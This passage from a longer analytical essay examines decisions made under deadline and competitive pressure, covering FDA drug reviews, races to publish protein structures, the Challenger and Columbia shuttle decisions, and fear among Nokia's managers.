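But less flattering explanations are also possible. A drug that already carries the strongest warning has fewer warnings left to add, so it may need fewer later actions even if it is just as dangerous. The files cover only approved drugs, so if the most alarming disagreements ended in rejection, the disputed drugs in the files would look safer than disputed drugs in general. Some reviewers may also not have recorded their doubts.

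The study counts against using dissent as a simple warning sign. A useful next step would be to check whether drugs approved just before a deadline, or in December, have fewer recorded disagreements than others. MacGregor and colleagues worry that this kind of research may become harder because the FDA has moved towards publishing one integrated review instead of separate ones.

### The one-month reviews of 2025 and 2026

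In June 2025 the FDA announced a far greater acceleration, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which aimed to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that 22 drugs received vouchers and that the agency had approved 12 of them by November 2026, several at least eight months earlier than it otherwise would have.

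The programme kept the legal standard for approval but added a step to the procedure. After review teams made independent recommendations, a council discussed them with the agency's senior leaders before the relevant FDA centre made the final decision. It is doubtful that this step made reviews more careful, because the same leaders were running a programme meant to speed them up. Critics suspected that companies received favourable treatment for meeting President Trump's demands, such as lowering prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

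The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026, and no company has received a voucher since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, which the health department denies. McGovern adds that career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme.

The agency was also short of staff. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, describes it as still recovering from a mass departure in 2025. The 1992 law had at least provided money for more reviewers along with its deadlines. If Cohen and colleagues are right that December drugs do worse in busy years, shortening the timetable with fewer staff is risky.

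It will take years to learn whether the fast reviews missed anything. If the 12 approved drugs each face the same risk of withdrawal as the pre-deadline drugs in the 2008 study, about 7 per cent, there is a 41 per cent chance that none is ever withdrawn. At the lower rate for drugs approved at other times, the chance is 80 per cent. So having no withdrawals would be only weak evidence that the reviews were thorough.

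Comparing these drugs with ordinary ones will also be difficult, because officials chose them for reasons such as affordability and domestic manufacturing. Older expedited pathways present a similar problem, because some deliberately accept less complete evidence for drugs that treat seriously ill patients. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* notes that drugs from expedited pathways more often need safety action later, but this may reflect risks the agency knowingly accepted rather than a hurried review.

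## Structural biology laboratories racing to publish first

FDA reviewers hurry to meet deadlines, but scientists often hurry to beat rivals, since whoever publishes a discovery first gets most of the credit. Publishing is a release decision too, and a laboratory that spends another month checking its results may lose the credit to a rival.

It is usually hard to tell whether races to publish first make research worse, because most fields have no objective way to score research quality. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is an exception. Typically, a scientist grows a protein into crystals, fires X-rays at them and builds a model of the protein's atoms that fits the resulting pattern. More work usually improves the fit, so she has to decide when the model is good enough.

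Journals require scientists to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive to test whether competition lowers quality. They combined three measures into one index: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the model fits data not used to build it, and how many of the protein's bond angles are physically unlikely. The archive calculates or checks all three, so a laboratory cannot inflate its own scores. It also records key dates and groups similar proteins together, which let Hill and Stein identify when two teams were working on the same protein at the same time.

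### Why a calm scientist would hurry

In Hill and Stein's model, two teams may start the same project. Each decides how many years, m, to work on it before publishing. Quality, Q(m), rises with m, but more and more slowly. The project's potential, P, is what it would be worth if done perfectly. The first team to publish receives a share w of the project's value, and the second receives a smaller share s. Neither can see how far the other has got. A team that has started chooses m to maximize

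e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [c × w + (1 − c) × s]

where r is the rate at which it discounts the future and c is its chance of finishing first.

A team with no possible rival stops when Q′(m)/Q(m) = r, meaning that further work improves quality at a proportional rate of only r. Now suppose there is a chance g that a rival has also started, at some unknown time up to Δ years earlier or later. Hill and Stein show that both teams then stop when

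Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(w − s) / [Δ(2w − g(w − s))]

The extra term is the expected harm from the added risk of losing. It makes each team stop sooner, when more work would still bring a worthwhile improvement. The term is larger when a rival is more likely, when losing does more harm, or when the teams probably started close together.

P does not appear in this rule, so teams rush promising projects only because such projects attract more rivals. Each team invests more in starting a promising project, which raises g for the other team.

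As an example with invented figures, let Q(m) = 1 − e^(−m), r = 0.1, Δ = 1, w = 1 and s = 0.4.

| Chance of a rival | Years of work | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.68 |

The model includes no fear or excitement. Both teams know the chance that a rival exists, want the same things throughout and correctly predict what they will want, yet they still publish worse work when they have rivals. Rushed work under rivalry is therefore not by itself evidence of a hot state, whether the rivals are laboratories or AI developers, because a calm decision-maker with the same incentives would also rush.

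Hurrying doesn't help the teams either, because when both hurry equally, each still wins half the races. In the example, if each team has a 50% chance of facing a rival, it can expect 0.57 of the project's potential, but it could expect 0.61 if both took 2.4 years. They still hurry because if both took that long, either could gain by finishing slightly sooner.

### The most promising proteins get the worst models

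To test the model, Hill and Stein needed to know how promising each protein looked before anyone solved its structure. They used a statistical method to predict how often other scientists would cite the paper on each one in its first three years. The method selected predictors from more than 4,000 characteristics that scientists could have known in advance, such as the protein's type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rankings, but they were right on average across the whole range.

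They then examined 16,215 structures from ordinary laboratories, each the first of its kind in the archive, and compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted potential with those at the 10th.

- The promising proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, compared with about 6 per cent for the unpromising ones.
- Teams took about two and a half months less to go from X-ray data to a finished structure, a step that took about 1.8 years for unpromising proteins.
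- Quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The result for time is the weakest, because the archive doesn't record when a team began growing its crystals, which can be the slowest step.

Allowing for the size of the molecule, which might make promising proteins harder to solve, reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. The same senior scientist also tended to produce worse models of promising proteins than of unpromising ones, so the difference probably isn't just due to careless scientists choosing promising proteins.

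In a more direct test of competition, structures from actual races were not measurably worse than others. Hill and Stein respond that teams react to the risk of a race, and that an actual race is a very noisy measure of that risk. They therefore compared human proteins with those of other species, since human proteins attract more competition. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures were about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. That is a large difference in quality for a small increase in racing, so either the archive doesn't record most of the competition that scientists perceive, which is plausible, or human proteins differ in some other way.

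### Scientists with less reason to race

The best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to solve a wide variety of proteins and make the results public. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so being first matters less to them. If promising proteins are just harder to solve, the quality of these groups' models should drop as much for those proteins as it does at other laboratories.

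The table shows how the results changed between an unpromising protein and a promising one, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates.

| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

Structural-genomics groups were faster than the other laboratories with every kind of protein, by more than a year on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper. The relevant comparison is therefore how each group's time changed with a protein's promise. Structural-genomics groups spent more time on promising proteins than on less promising ones, while the other laboratories spent less. For the least promising proteins, quality was about the same in both groups.

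This suggests competition accounts for more than half of the drop in quality at ordinary laboratories. The share could be larger, because the structural-genomics groups may care somewhat about coming first. It could be smaller, because those groups worked on simpler and less studied proteins and may have avoided promising ones that looked difficult.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They told some to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and others that this was unlikely. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. The group with a likely rival scored only 3.4 per cent lower on planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments. A larger survey found broadly similar effects in other sciences.

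The scientists answering this survey were presumably calm, so scientists plan at least some of their haste while calm. If they are like the smokers who underestimated their cravings, they may skip more checks in a real race than they expect to. Nobody seems to have compared such plans with what the same scientists later did.

### The cost of doing it twice

Later teams eventually recover about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. They generally have to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch, and the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average. In the meantime, a poor structure may be good enough to show what a protein does but too imprecise for designing a drug.

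Hill and Stein estimated the cost of this repeated work by multiplying the number of repeat structures by the cost of each. Depending on what counts as a repeat, there were between 18,963 and 54,816 of them, at $80,000 to $160,000 each. The total since 1971 is therefore between

18,963 × $80,000 ≈ $1.5 billion

and

54,816 × $160,000 ≈ $8.8 billion.

The lower half of this range seems more believable, because the largest count includes tens of thousands of repeats that did not improve quality. Even the smallest count attributes every improved structure to racing, although scientists would have redone some old structures anyway as equipment got better. However, the estimate leaves out the harm from waiting years for a good structure. It also leaves out the benefits of competition, such as greater effort and earlier publication, and Hill and Stein do not say how much competition would be best.

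Structural biologists once had an informal rule that prevented much of this waste. After a team announced that it had crystallized a protein, others usually let it finish the work. The rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals now try to reduce the penalty for losing by accepting papers from teams that were narrowly beaten to publication. In the model, this brings s closer to w, and if the two were equal, the extra term would disappear and nobody would have a reason to hurry. Neither the informal rule nor the journals' policy requires researchers to become calmer.

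### What losing a race costs

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured how much teams lose by coming second. It identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. Deposits stay hidden until release, so the losing team had finished the work independently.

In one of these races, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme complex in March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one a week later. The Irvine team's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden team's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, a much less prominent journal, and received 39.

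On average, losing papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than winning ones and were about 20 per cent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. But 85 per cent of losing papers were still published, compared with 88 per cent of winners, and they received 44 per cent of the combined citations to both papers in a race. The effect on careers was more serious. Scientists on losing teams received 20 per cent fewer citations over the next five years, and those early in their careers received 34 per cent fewer.

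The winning teams already had slightly better reputations, which could exaggerate these losses, but adjusting for the teams' records barely changed the results for the papers.

### What scientists expect it to cost

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) reports 877 respondents, while the published paper reports 822. The scientists estimated their chance of losing a race between submission and publication, and what would happen if they lost. The last column covers races like the imagined one, in which a team lost early in the process and one of the papers appeared in a top journal.

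| | Scientists' average estimate | All projects | Most similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

In the last column, which is the fairest comparison, scientists overestimated the chance of losing by a factor of about three, not nine as the figure for all projects suggests. They also overestimated the loss of citations by a factor of about four. Multiplying the chance of losing by the loss of citations gives an expected loss of about 16 per cent of citations by the scientists' estimates and about 1 per cent by the data.

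Some of the gap may come from different definitions of losing. Hill and Stein counted a loss only when a rival released a very similar structure, but a scientist may feel beaten when a rival publishes a different kind of paper that makes the same point about her protein. This could explain much of the gap in the chance of losing, but it doesn't obviously explain why scientists expected such severe consequences.

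The model assumes that teams judge the risks correctly, so teams that exaggerate them would rush more than it predicts. In the earlier example, the loser got 0.4 of the winner's reward, close to what the scientists expected. The citation data for all projects suggest that the loser gets 0.79. If both teams knew this, they would work for 2.0 years instead of 1.5 when there is a 50% chance of a rival.

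### Emotion, poor information or caution

The exaggeration could come from fear, but the survey doesn't show that respondents were in a hot state. Hill and Stein asked about an imaginary project, probably on an ordinary working day, and nothing suggests that the respondents' pessimism was temporary. Scientists in the middle of a race might be even more pessimistic, but the survey didn't test this.

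Poor information is a simpler explanation. Structural biologists are secretive about unfinished work, and they hear about dramatic defeats but not about projects that no rival was working on. Vivid examples may make an event seem more likely, as with the managers who had just seen a hurricane nearby. This explanation fits less well with the finding that scientists with strong publication records, who had presumably seen more races, gave the same 27 per cent chance of losing as those with weaker records. But even an experienced scientist has seen only a small part of the field.

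The pessimism might also be useful caution. Losing can hurt a young scientist's career, so she might reasonably prepare for a worse outcome than she expects. However, she protects herself by hurrying, which leaves less time to catch mistakes and makes the work less reliable for everyone who uses it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by paying scientists for accurate estimates and giving a random half of them the true figures. If the problem is poor information, the informed half should become less pessimistic and spend longer on their next structures. If it is deliberate caution, payment alone should make the estimates more accurate, but the scientists should still hurry. If it is fear, estimates should jump when scientists hear about a rival and fall back later, even if the danger stays the same.

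The last prediction is hard to test because news of a rival usually also changes a laboratory's actual risk of losing. A better test would look at laboratories that see a team down the corridor lose a race over an unrelated protein, since that defeat reveals little about their own risk. If their next few structures are rushed and poor, and the effect fades within months, a temporary reaction is a good explanation. The archive already has the dates and quality scores for such a study, and Hill and Stein matched 71 per cent of the published papers to an institution.

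Neither the archive nor the survey can show whether working in a team increases or reduces the exaggeration. The archive contains each laboratory's final decision but not what its members would have decided on their own, and the survey asked individual scientists.

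## The decision to launch Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, a presidential commission, then questioned the people who had debated the launch the night before. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs that debate almost hour by hour. The witnesses were speaking after a disaster, and some had reputations to protect, but people on opposite sides of the debate agree about most of what happened.

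### A rubber seal in the cold

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. At ignition the pressure opened each joint slightly, so the first ring had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. The second ring was supposed to stop any hot gas that got past the first.

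Rubber stiffens in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared the difference to that between pushing a brick and pushing a sponge into a crack. In tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. A ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. On the coldest launch before Challenger's, in January 1985, the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas got past the first ring at two of the joints between segments and turned the grease behind it black.

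### The evening of 27 January

High winds had stopped an attempt to launch Challenger that day, and forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. A Marshall manager asked Thiokol whether the cold was a concern. Thiokol's engineers in Utah decided it was, and at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time they told Marshall the launch should wait until at least noon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay. He suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program from Houston. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and did not warn Aldrich.

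A longer call began at 8:45 with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Nobody had invited a safety representative. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, and Robert Lund, their vice president, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice.

Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the reasoning because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so the damage did not seem to depend on temperature. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might keep NASA from launching until April. (He recalled making the remark about April but not when, and he thought only people in Florida had heard it.) George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by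 the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which in effect gave Thiokol a veto.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion in Utah lasted about 30 minutes. Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint. Both gave up when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then made the decision among themselves.

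At 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Off the line, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry.

| Who | What he had to decide |
|---|---|
| Boisjoly and Thompson, Thiokol engineers | Whether the evidence about cold justified a warning |
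| Lund, Thiokol | What temperature limit to recommend |
| Mason, Thiokol | How to settle the disagreement in Utah |
| Kilminster, Thiokol | Whether the company would recommend launching |
| Hardy, Marshall | Whether Marshall's engineers accepted Thiokol's analysis |
| Mulloy, Marshall | Whether the boosters were ready |
| Reinartz, Marshall | Whether to tell Aldrich |
| Aldrich and his superior, Jesse Moore | Whether to launch |

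Aldrich and Moore made their decision without knowing about the dispute. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich around 11:30 p.m., but they discussed the ships that would recover the boosters and did not mention the O-rings. The launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center did not know about the dispute either. Mulloy testified that the problem belonged at his level and that his level had resolved it.

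At 5 a.m. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F but that everyone now agreed to launch. Lucas was outside the formal launch chain, and he told nobody. He and the launch director later testified that full information would have changed their minds. Such a claim is easy to make after an accident, and Lucas had known enough that morning to ask more questions.

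### Fourteen people and four votes

The case shows unusually clearly what procedure did to the members' judgments. About ten engineers and four managers attended the private discussion in Utah. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching before, during or after it. Only he and Thompson kept objecting strongly, and some of the others later said they could support the decision. Even so, a poll of the whole room, which Mason did not take, would probably have come out against the launch.

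Once Mason had narrowed the vote to four managers, pressure from Marshall only had to affect those four and didn't need to change most people's opinions. This resembles the earlier example of a committee whose lone objector gives in before a launch.

The question is why those four changed their recommendation, and why Marshall pushed them to.

### The case for pressure

On one account, schedule pressure and a heated exchange damaged people's judgment that night. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and hoped to reach 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that even nine had strained the system. On 6 January, tired shift workers had contributed to a serious fuelling error less than five minutes before another shuttle's scheduled lift-off. Despite rumours about a presidential speech, the Commission found no evidence that the White House or anyone else outside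 NASA had pushed for Challenger's launch.

Lund's testimony is the best evidence for this account. He said that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it ended up trying to prove that it was not. He noticed the switch only days later. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer".

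But that phrase describes an incentive, and a calm manager can also want to please a customer. In July 1985, when he faced no launch decision, Boisjoly warned in a memo that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not fix the seals. The company's managers presumably knew that displeasing Marshall could be expensive.

The people who made the decision also denied that it was heated. Lund and Mason remembered the managers' final discussion as unemotional, and Mason said Hardy's "appalled" made little difference to him. Hardy thought the call was like many earlier ones. These denials are weak evidence, since the empathy gap also affects memory. But the strongest feelings on record are those of people who opposed the launch. Boisjoly, who was right about the danger, wrote in 1985 of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and he left the room on 27 January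 feeling "badly defeated".

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She at first thought managers had knowingly broken the rules, but the documents changed her mind. Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, describes the concept she made famous, normalization of deviance. It occurs when people gradually come to accept, through ordinary review, a risk they once considered abnormal. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan calls the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

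Her explanation has three elements.

The work group, the Marshall and Thiokol staff responsible for the boosters, came to share a view of the risk. The original design assumed that hot gas would never touch the rings, but in February 1984 gas eroded rings at two joints on one flight. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and found in a laboratory test that a ring still sealed after losing 0.095 inches. Managers then treated erosion as an event with a safety margin of about 5 per cent, rather than one that should never occur, and approved the next flight while accepting that it might happen again.

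The culture of production made trade-offs between safety, cost and schedule "normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike", in Vaughan's words as quoted by SuperSummary. For example, NASA held Challenger's main readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found that gas had eroded a ring between two of that shuttle's booster segments. That shuttle had launched at 58°F, the third-coldest launch up to then. Nobody broke a rule by holding the review so early, but the reviewers could not consider the most recent evidence about cold.

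Structural secrecy means that an organization's structure keeps information from people who need it, even if nobody intends to hide anything. After the 53°F flight, Thiokol and Marshall noted in an 18-page analysis that cold made gas more likely to get past a ring. By the time the issue reached NASA's top-level review in February 1985, they had cut the analysis to one chart that did not mention temperature. The Rogers Commission also describes how, in 1983, NASA stopped requiring centers like Marshall to report most flight-safety problems to the shuttle program's manager, to streamline paperwork. Nothing in the testimony suggests that Mulloy kept quiet because he feared Aldrich, whereas fear of superiors is central to the Nokia case.

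According to Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, Vaughan did not think the work group's habits were enough on their own. The other two elements explain why those habits lasted: production pressure gave people little reason to stop, and the structure kept outsiders from noticing.

### What the calmer reviews accepted

If Vaughan is right, people should have reasoned in much the same way when no launch was hours away. This prediction can be checked because the Rogers Commission traced the history of the seals through years of reviews.

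| Date | What NASA or Thiokol found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a first ring between segments, to a depth that no later flight exceeded at those joints | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not work as a backup | Waived the rule that required a backup |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring at 53°F | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
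| April 1985 | At a nozzle joint, the first ring had never sealed and the second was damaged | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| August 1985 | The lack of a good second seal between segments was "most critical" | Told headquarters it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a fix |

The left-hand column gives the dates of the flights, decisions or briefings. Inspections sometimes took place weeks later. None of these responses resulted from a late-night argument.

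Thiokol's managers also relied on old arguments on 27 January. They concluded that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the second ring would seal if the first did not. Thiokol and Marshall had used both arguments for years, even after NASA officially stopped treating the second ring as a reliable backup. Mason said that only the private discussion had made it clear that a ring still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, but that result had already appeared in a 1983 flight review. According to Mulloy, the tests on damaged rings took place at ordinary temperatures, so they did not address the engineers' worry about stiff rubber. He did have two tests in which undamaged rings sealed at 30°F, but in a test device rather than a real joint.

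The most important analytical mistake was leaving out the flights without damage. On the night of the call, people compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. When the Commission counted every flight, it found damaged rings between segments on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

Part of that contrast could have another cause. All four cold flights took place after January 1984, when NASA had begun checking these joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which seems to have led to damage. But the pattern holds among those later flights alone. Six of the 15 had damage between segments, including the four coldest. If temperature made no difference, that would happen about one time in 90. NASA and Thiokol had plenty of time to make this comparison in the year after the 53°F flight, but neither did. Boisjoly and his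 colleagues did not make it on the night either, so Mulloy's demand for better evidence was partly fair.

This comparison supports Vaughan's explanation of why the managers found the damage tolerable, but her explanation accounts less well for their willingness to launch so far outside their experience. Boisjoly, too, had accepted some damage, but only at temperatures at which the shuttle had already flown. The forecast for 28 January was 27 degrees below the coldest of those. Managers had ignored that kind of limit before. The nozzle ring that failed in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, when the latest prediction allowed at most 0.070. They kept flying, but they had at least found a specific cause, a faulty leak check, and changed the check. They had no comparable answer to the cold on 27 January.

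### Who had to prove what

Schedule pressure or a hot state would explain more if the standard of proof changed only that night. Boisjoly and Lund both described such a change. Readiness reviews normally required a contractor to show that its hardware was safe, but now Thiokol had to show that its hardware was unsafe. No honest engineer could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that anyone who had "proved" that the seals would fail would have been wrong about five of the six joints between segments.

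Mulloy's behaviour a year earlier supports their description. A week after the 53°F launch, he sent an urgent message demanding a summary of every case of erosion and the reasons for accepting it. The message put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly, and in January 1986 he shifted it to those who wanted to wait.

But the burden of proof had already begun to shift in calmer times. A launch constraint was supposed to keep the shuttle grounded until somebody had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. Mulloy made launching the default by waiving the constraint for flight after flight in routine reviews. On 27 January he could also see himself as defending an existing rule. Thiokol had certified the boosters on 9 January, and it now wanted a new temperature limit that would also apply to later flights. A request to wait until the afternoon had become an argument about a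 permanent rule, and it seems reasonable to ask for more evidence for a permanent rule.

The next morning, Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told Aldrich it could not assure him that launching with so much ice on the pad was safe. NASA's engineers had calculated that the ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead. The Commission thought that NASA again seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. Aldrich had not taken part in the argument about the rings, so the heat of that argument cannot explain his decision. Either the habit of asking for such proof was more widespread than Lund realized, or the delayed launch was putting pressure on everyone.

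The comparison also has a gap. By Lund's account, Thiokol had always come to Marshall to argue that it was ready, so the earlier reviews show only how Marshall treated a contractor that wanted to fly. Even in a quiet week, Marshall might have reacted the same way to a recommendation not to launch, but we can't tell, because it seems never to have received one before Challenger.

### Objections to Vaughan

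A defender of the pressure account can argue that the view of risk was not shared. In July 1985 Boisjoly called the accepted position on the joints mistaken and warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, opened a report about delays to the repair work with the word "HELP!" He had come to believe Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals, though he admitted he had not told the right people. If the engineers closest to the problem saw the danger, a culture in which people no longer noticed it is an odd explanation for the launch.

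People did not always follow the rules. NASA required Marshall to tell the shuttle program's manager about launch constraints, but Marshall did not. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the seal problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked why, Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, replied, "Because I was asked to do it." The Commission was troubled by what it saw as Marshall's tendency to keep serious problems to itself, which sounds more deliberate than structural secrecy.

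Feynman described NASA's reasoning as "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe landing made the next risk seem smaller. Vaughan replied that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because both engineering analysis and past success had convinced people that flying was safe. Both descriptions fit the documents. Engineers did a lot of analysis, but when results exceeded their predictions, managers usually found a reason to keep flying.

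The objections show that Vaughan's account is incomplete, but they give little support to the idea of a hot state, because most of them concern things people did over months at their desks. Her account seems to better explain why Marshall's managers thought the launch was safe. Thiokol's reversal is harder to explain without the pressure of that evening, since its managers changed their advice within half an hour and without any new data about cold. But a valuable customer's displeasure may be enough to explain that reversal without a hot state.

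NASA grounded the shuttle after the accident, so no one could observe whether the same managers would have returned to a stricter standard once the pressure passed.

### Columbia

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. Foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had struck shuttles before without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to treat these strikes much as it had treated the damaged rings.

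The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported "intense schedule pressure". NASA had planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and the board considered this deadline artificial. In a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), the board wrote that the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation, and that managers dismissed suggestions that the date would be hard to meet. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* connects this pressure to normalization, in which managers trying to keep to the flight schedule increasingly accepted parts that performed below specification, reasoning that earlier flights had succeeded anyway.

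On this view, the two explanations of Challenger are partly the same, because schedule pressure gradually changed what people accepted instead of making them panic on a particular night. Pressure that lasts for years is not a hot state. Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the board's agreement with her is not independent support.

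*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) also quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager the board interviewed said there was no schedule pressure, while workers lower down all said there was a lot. The managers may have been protecting themselves. If both groups were sincere, the pressure fell mostly on people who did not make the final decisions, but it could still have affected those decisions through the work and the warnings that reached the managers.

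## Fear among Nokia's managers, 2005 to 2013

NASA's managers and workers disagreed about whether there was any schedule pressure. At Nokia, the Finnish company that dominated the mobile phone market in the 2000s, managers at several levels later said they had been afraid, though of different things.

Nokia's share of the world smartphone market fell from 49 per cent in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone, to 34 per cent in 2010, while Apple's rose from 3 to 16 per cent. In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) asked why Nokia had failed to produce a phone to match the iPhone. They conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts between November 2012 and February 2014. They asked people at different levels to describe the same events separately, and pressed for specific episodes instead of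 general impressions. They inferred fear when an interviewee described a possible harm they could not fully control, said they had been afraid, or remembered physical signs such as a racing heart.

### Two kinds of fear

Nokia's top managers feared rivals and investors. They knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and its operating system alarmed them because Apple had spent decades developing software for its computers. Nokia's system, Symbian, was old and hard to work with, and its replacement was years away. The managers worried that admitting this would hurt sales and morale, and that they would lose their jobs after a few bad quarters. They played down the iPhone in public while pressing their staff for touch-screen phones.

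Middle managers had little fear of Apple. Many thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the fast mobile connection of the time. They feared their superiors. Interviewees described the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, as shouting at people in front of their colleagues. One recalled another executive pounding a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Frequent reorganizations forced people to reapply for jobs, and Finland had few comparable employers. Middle managers also feared their peers, since anyone who exposed another unit's problems could expect the same in return.

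According to Vuori and Huy, the two fears combined in five steps.

1. Top managers demanded phones and software by dates that many middle managers privately thought impossible.
2. Middle managers agreed or kept quiet. One remembered wanting to challenge an "insanely optimistic" deadline, but his heart raced and he said nothing.
3. Top managers favoured people who promised more. One software manager who objected lost some responsibilities, because somebody else always said yes.
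4. When work fell behind, managers hid it. One described a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart to give a better impression.
5. Top managers knew little about software, so they could not spot the problems in a demonstration. They took the good reports as proof that their demands were realistic, and kept up the pressure.

The false reports distorted decisions about what to fix before a launch. One top manager recalled that phones came out one or two years late, though people always talked about them as a month or two from ready. A six-month repair looks like a serious delay when the launch seems to be two months away. If the executives had known the launch was 18 months away, they might have found time for the repair. A calm executive who believed the reports could have made the same mistake, so fear can affect a decision even if the people who make it are not afraid.

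### Four phones

The effects on releases varied.

| Phone | Launch | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| N95 | March 2007 | Nokia accepted compromises in the software to finish on time, and the phone became its most profitable ever |
| 5800 | October 2008 | Software problems made it about a year and a half late, but it sold well |
| N97 | June 2009 | Nokia launched it as a rival to the iPhone, with serious faults |
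| N8 | October 2010 | Nokia tested it, delayed it repeatedly and launched it about a year late |

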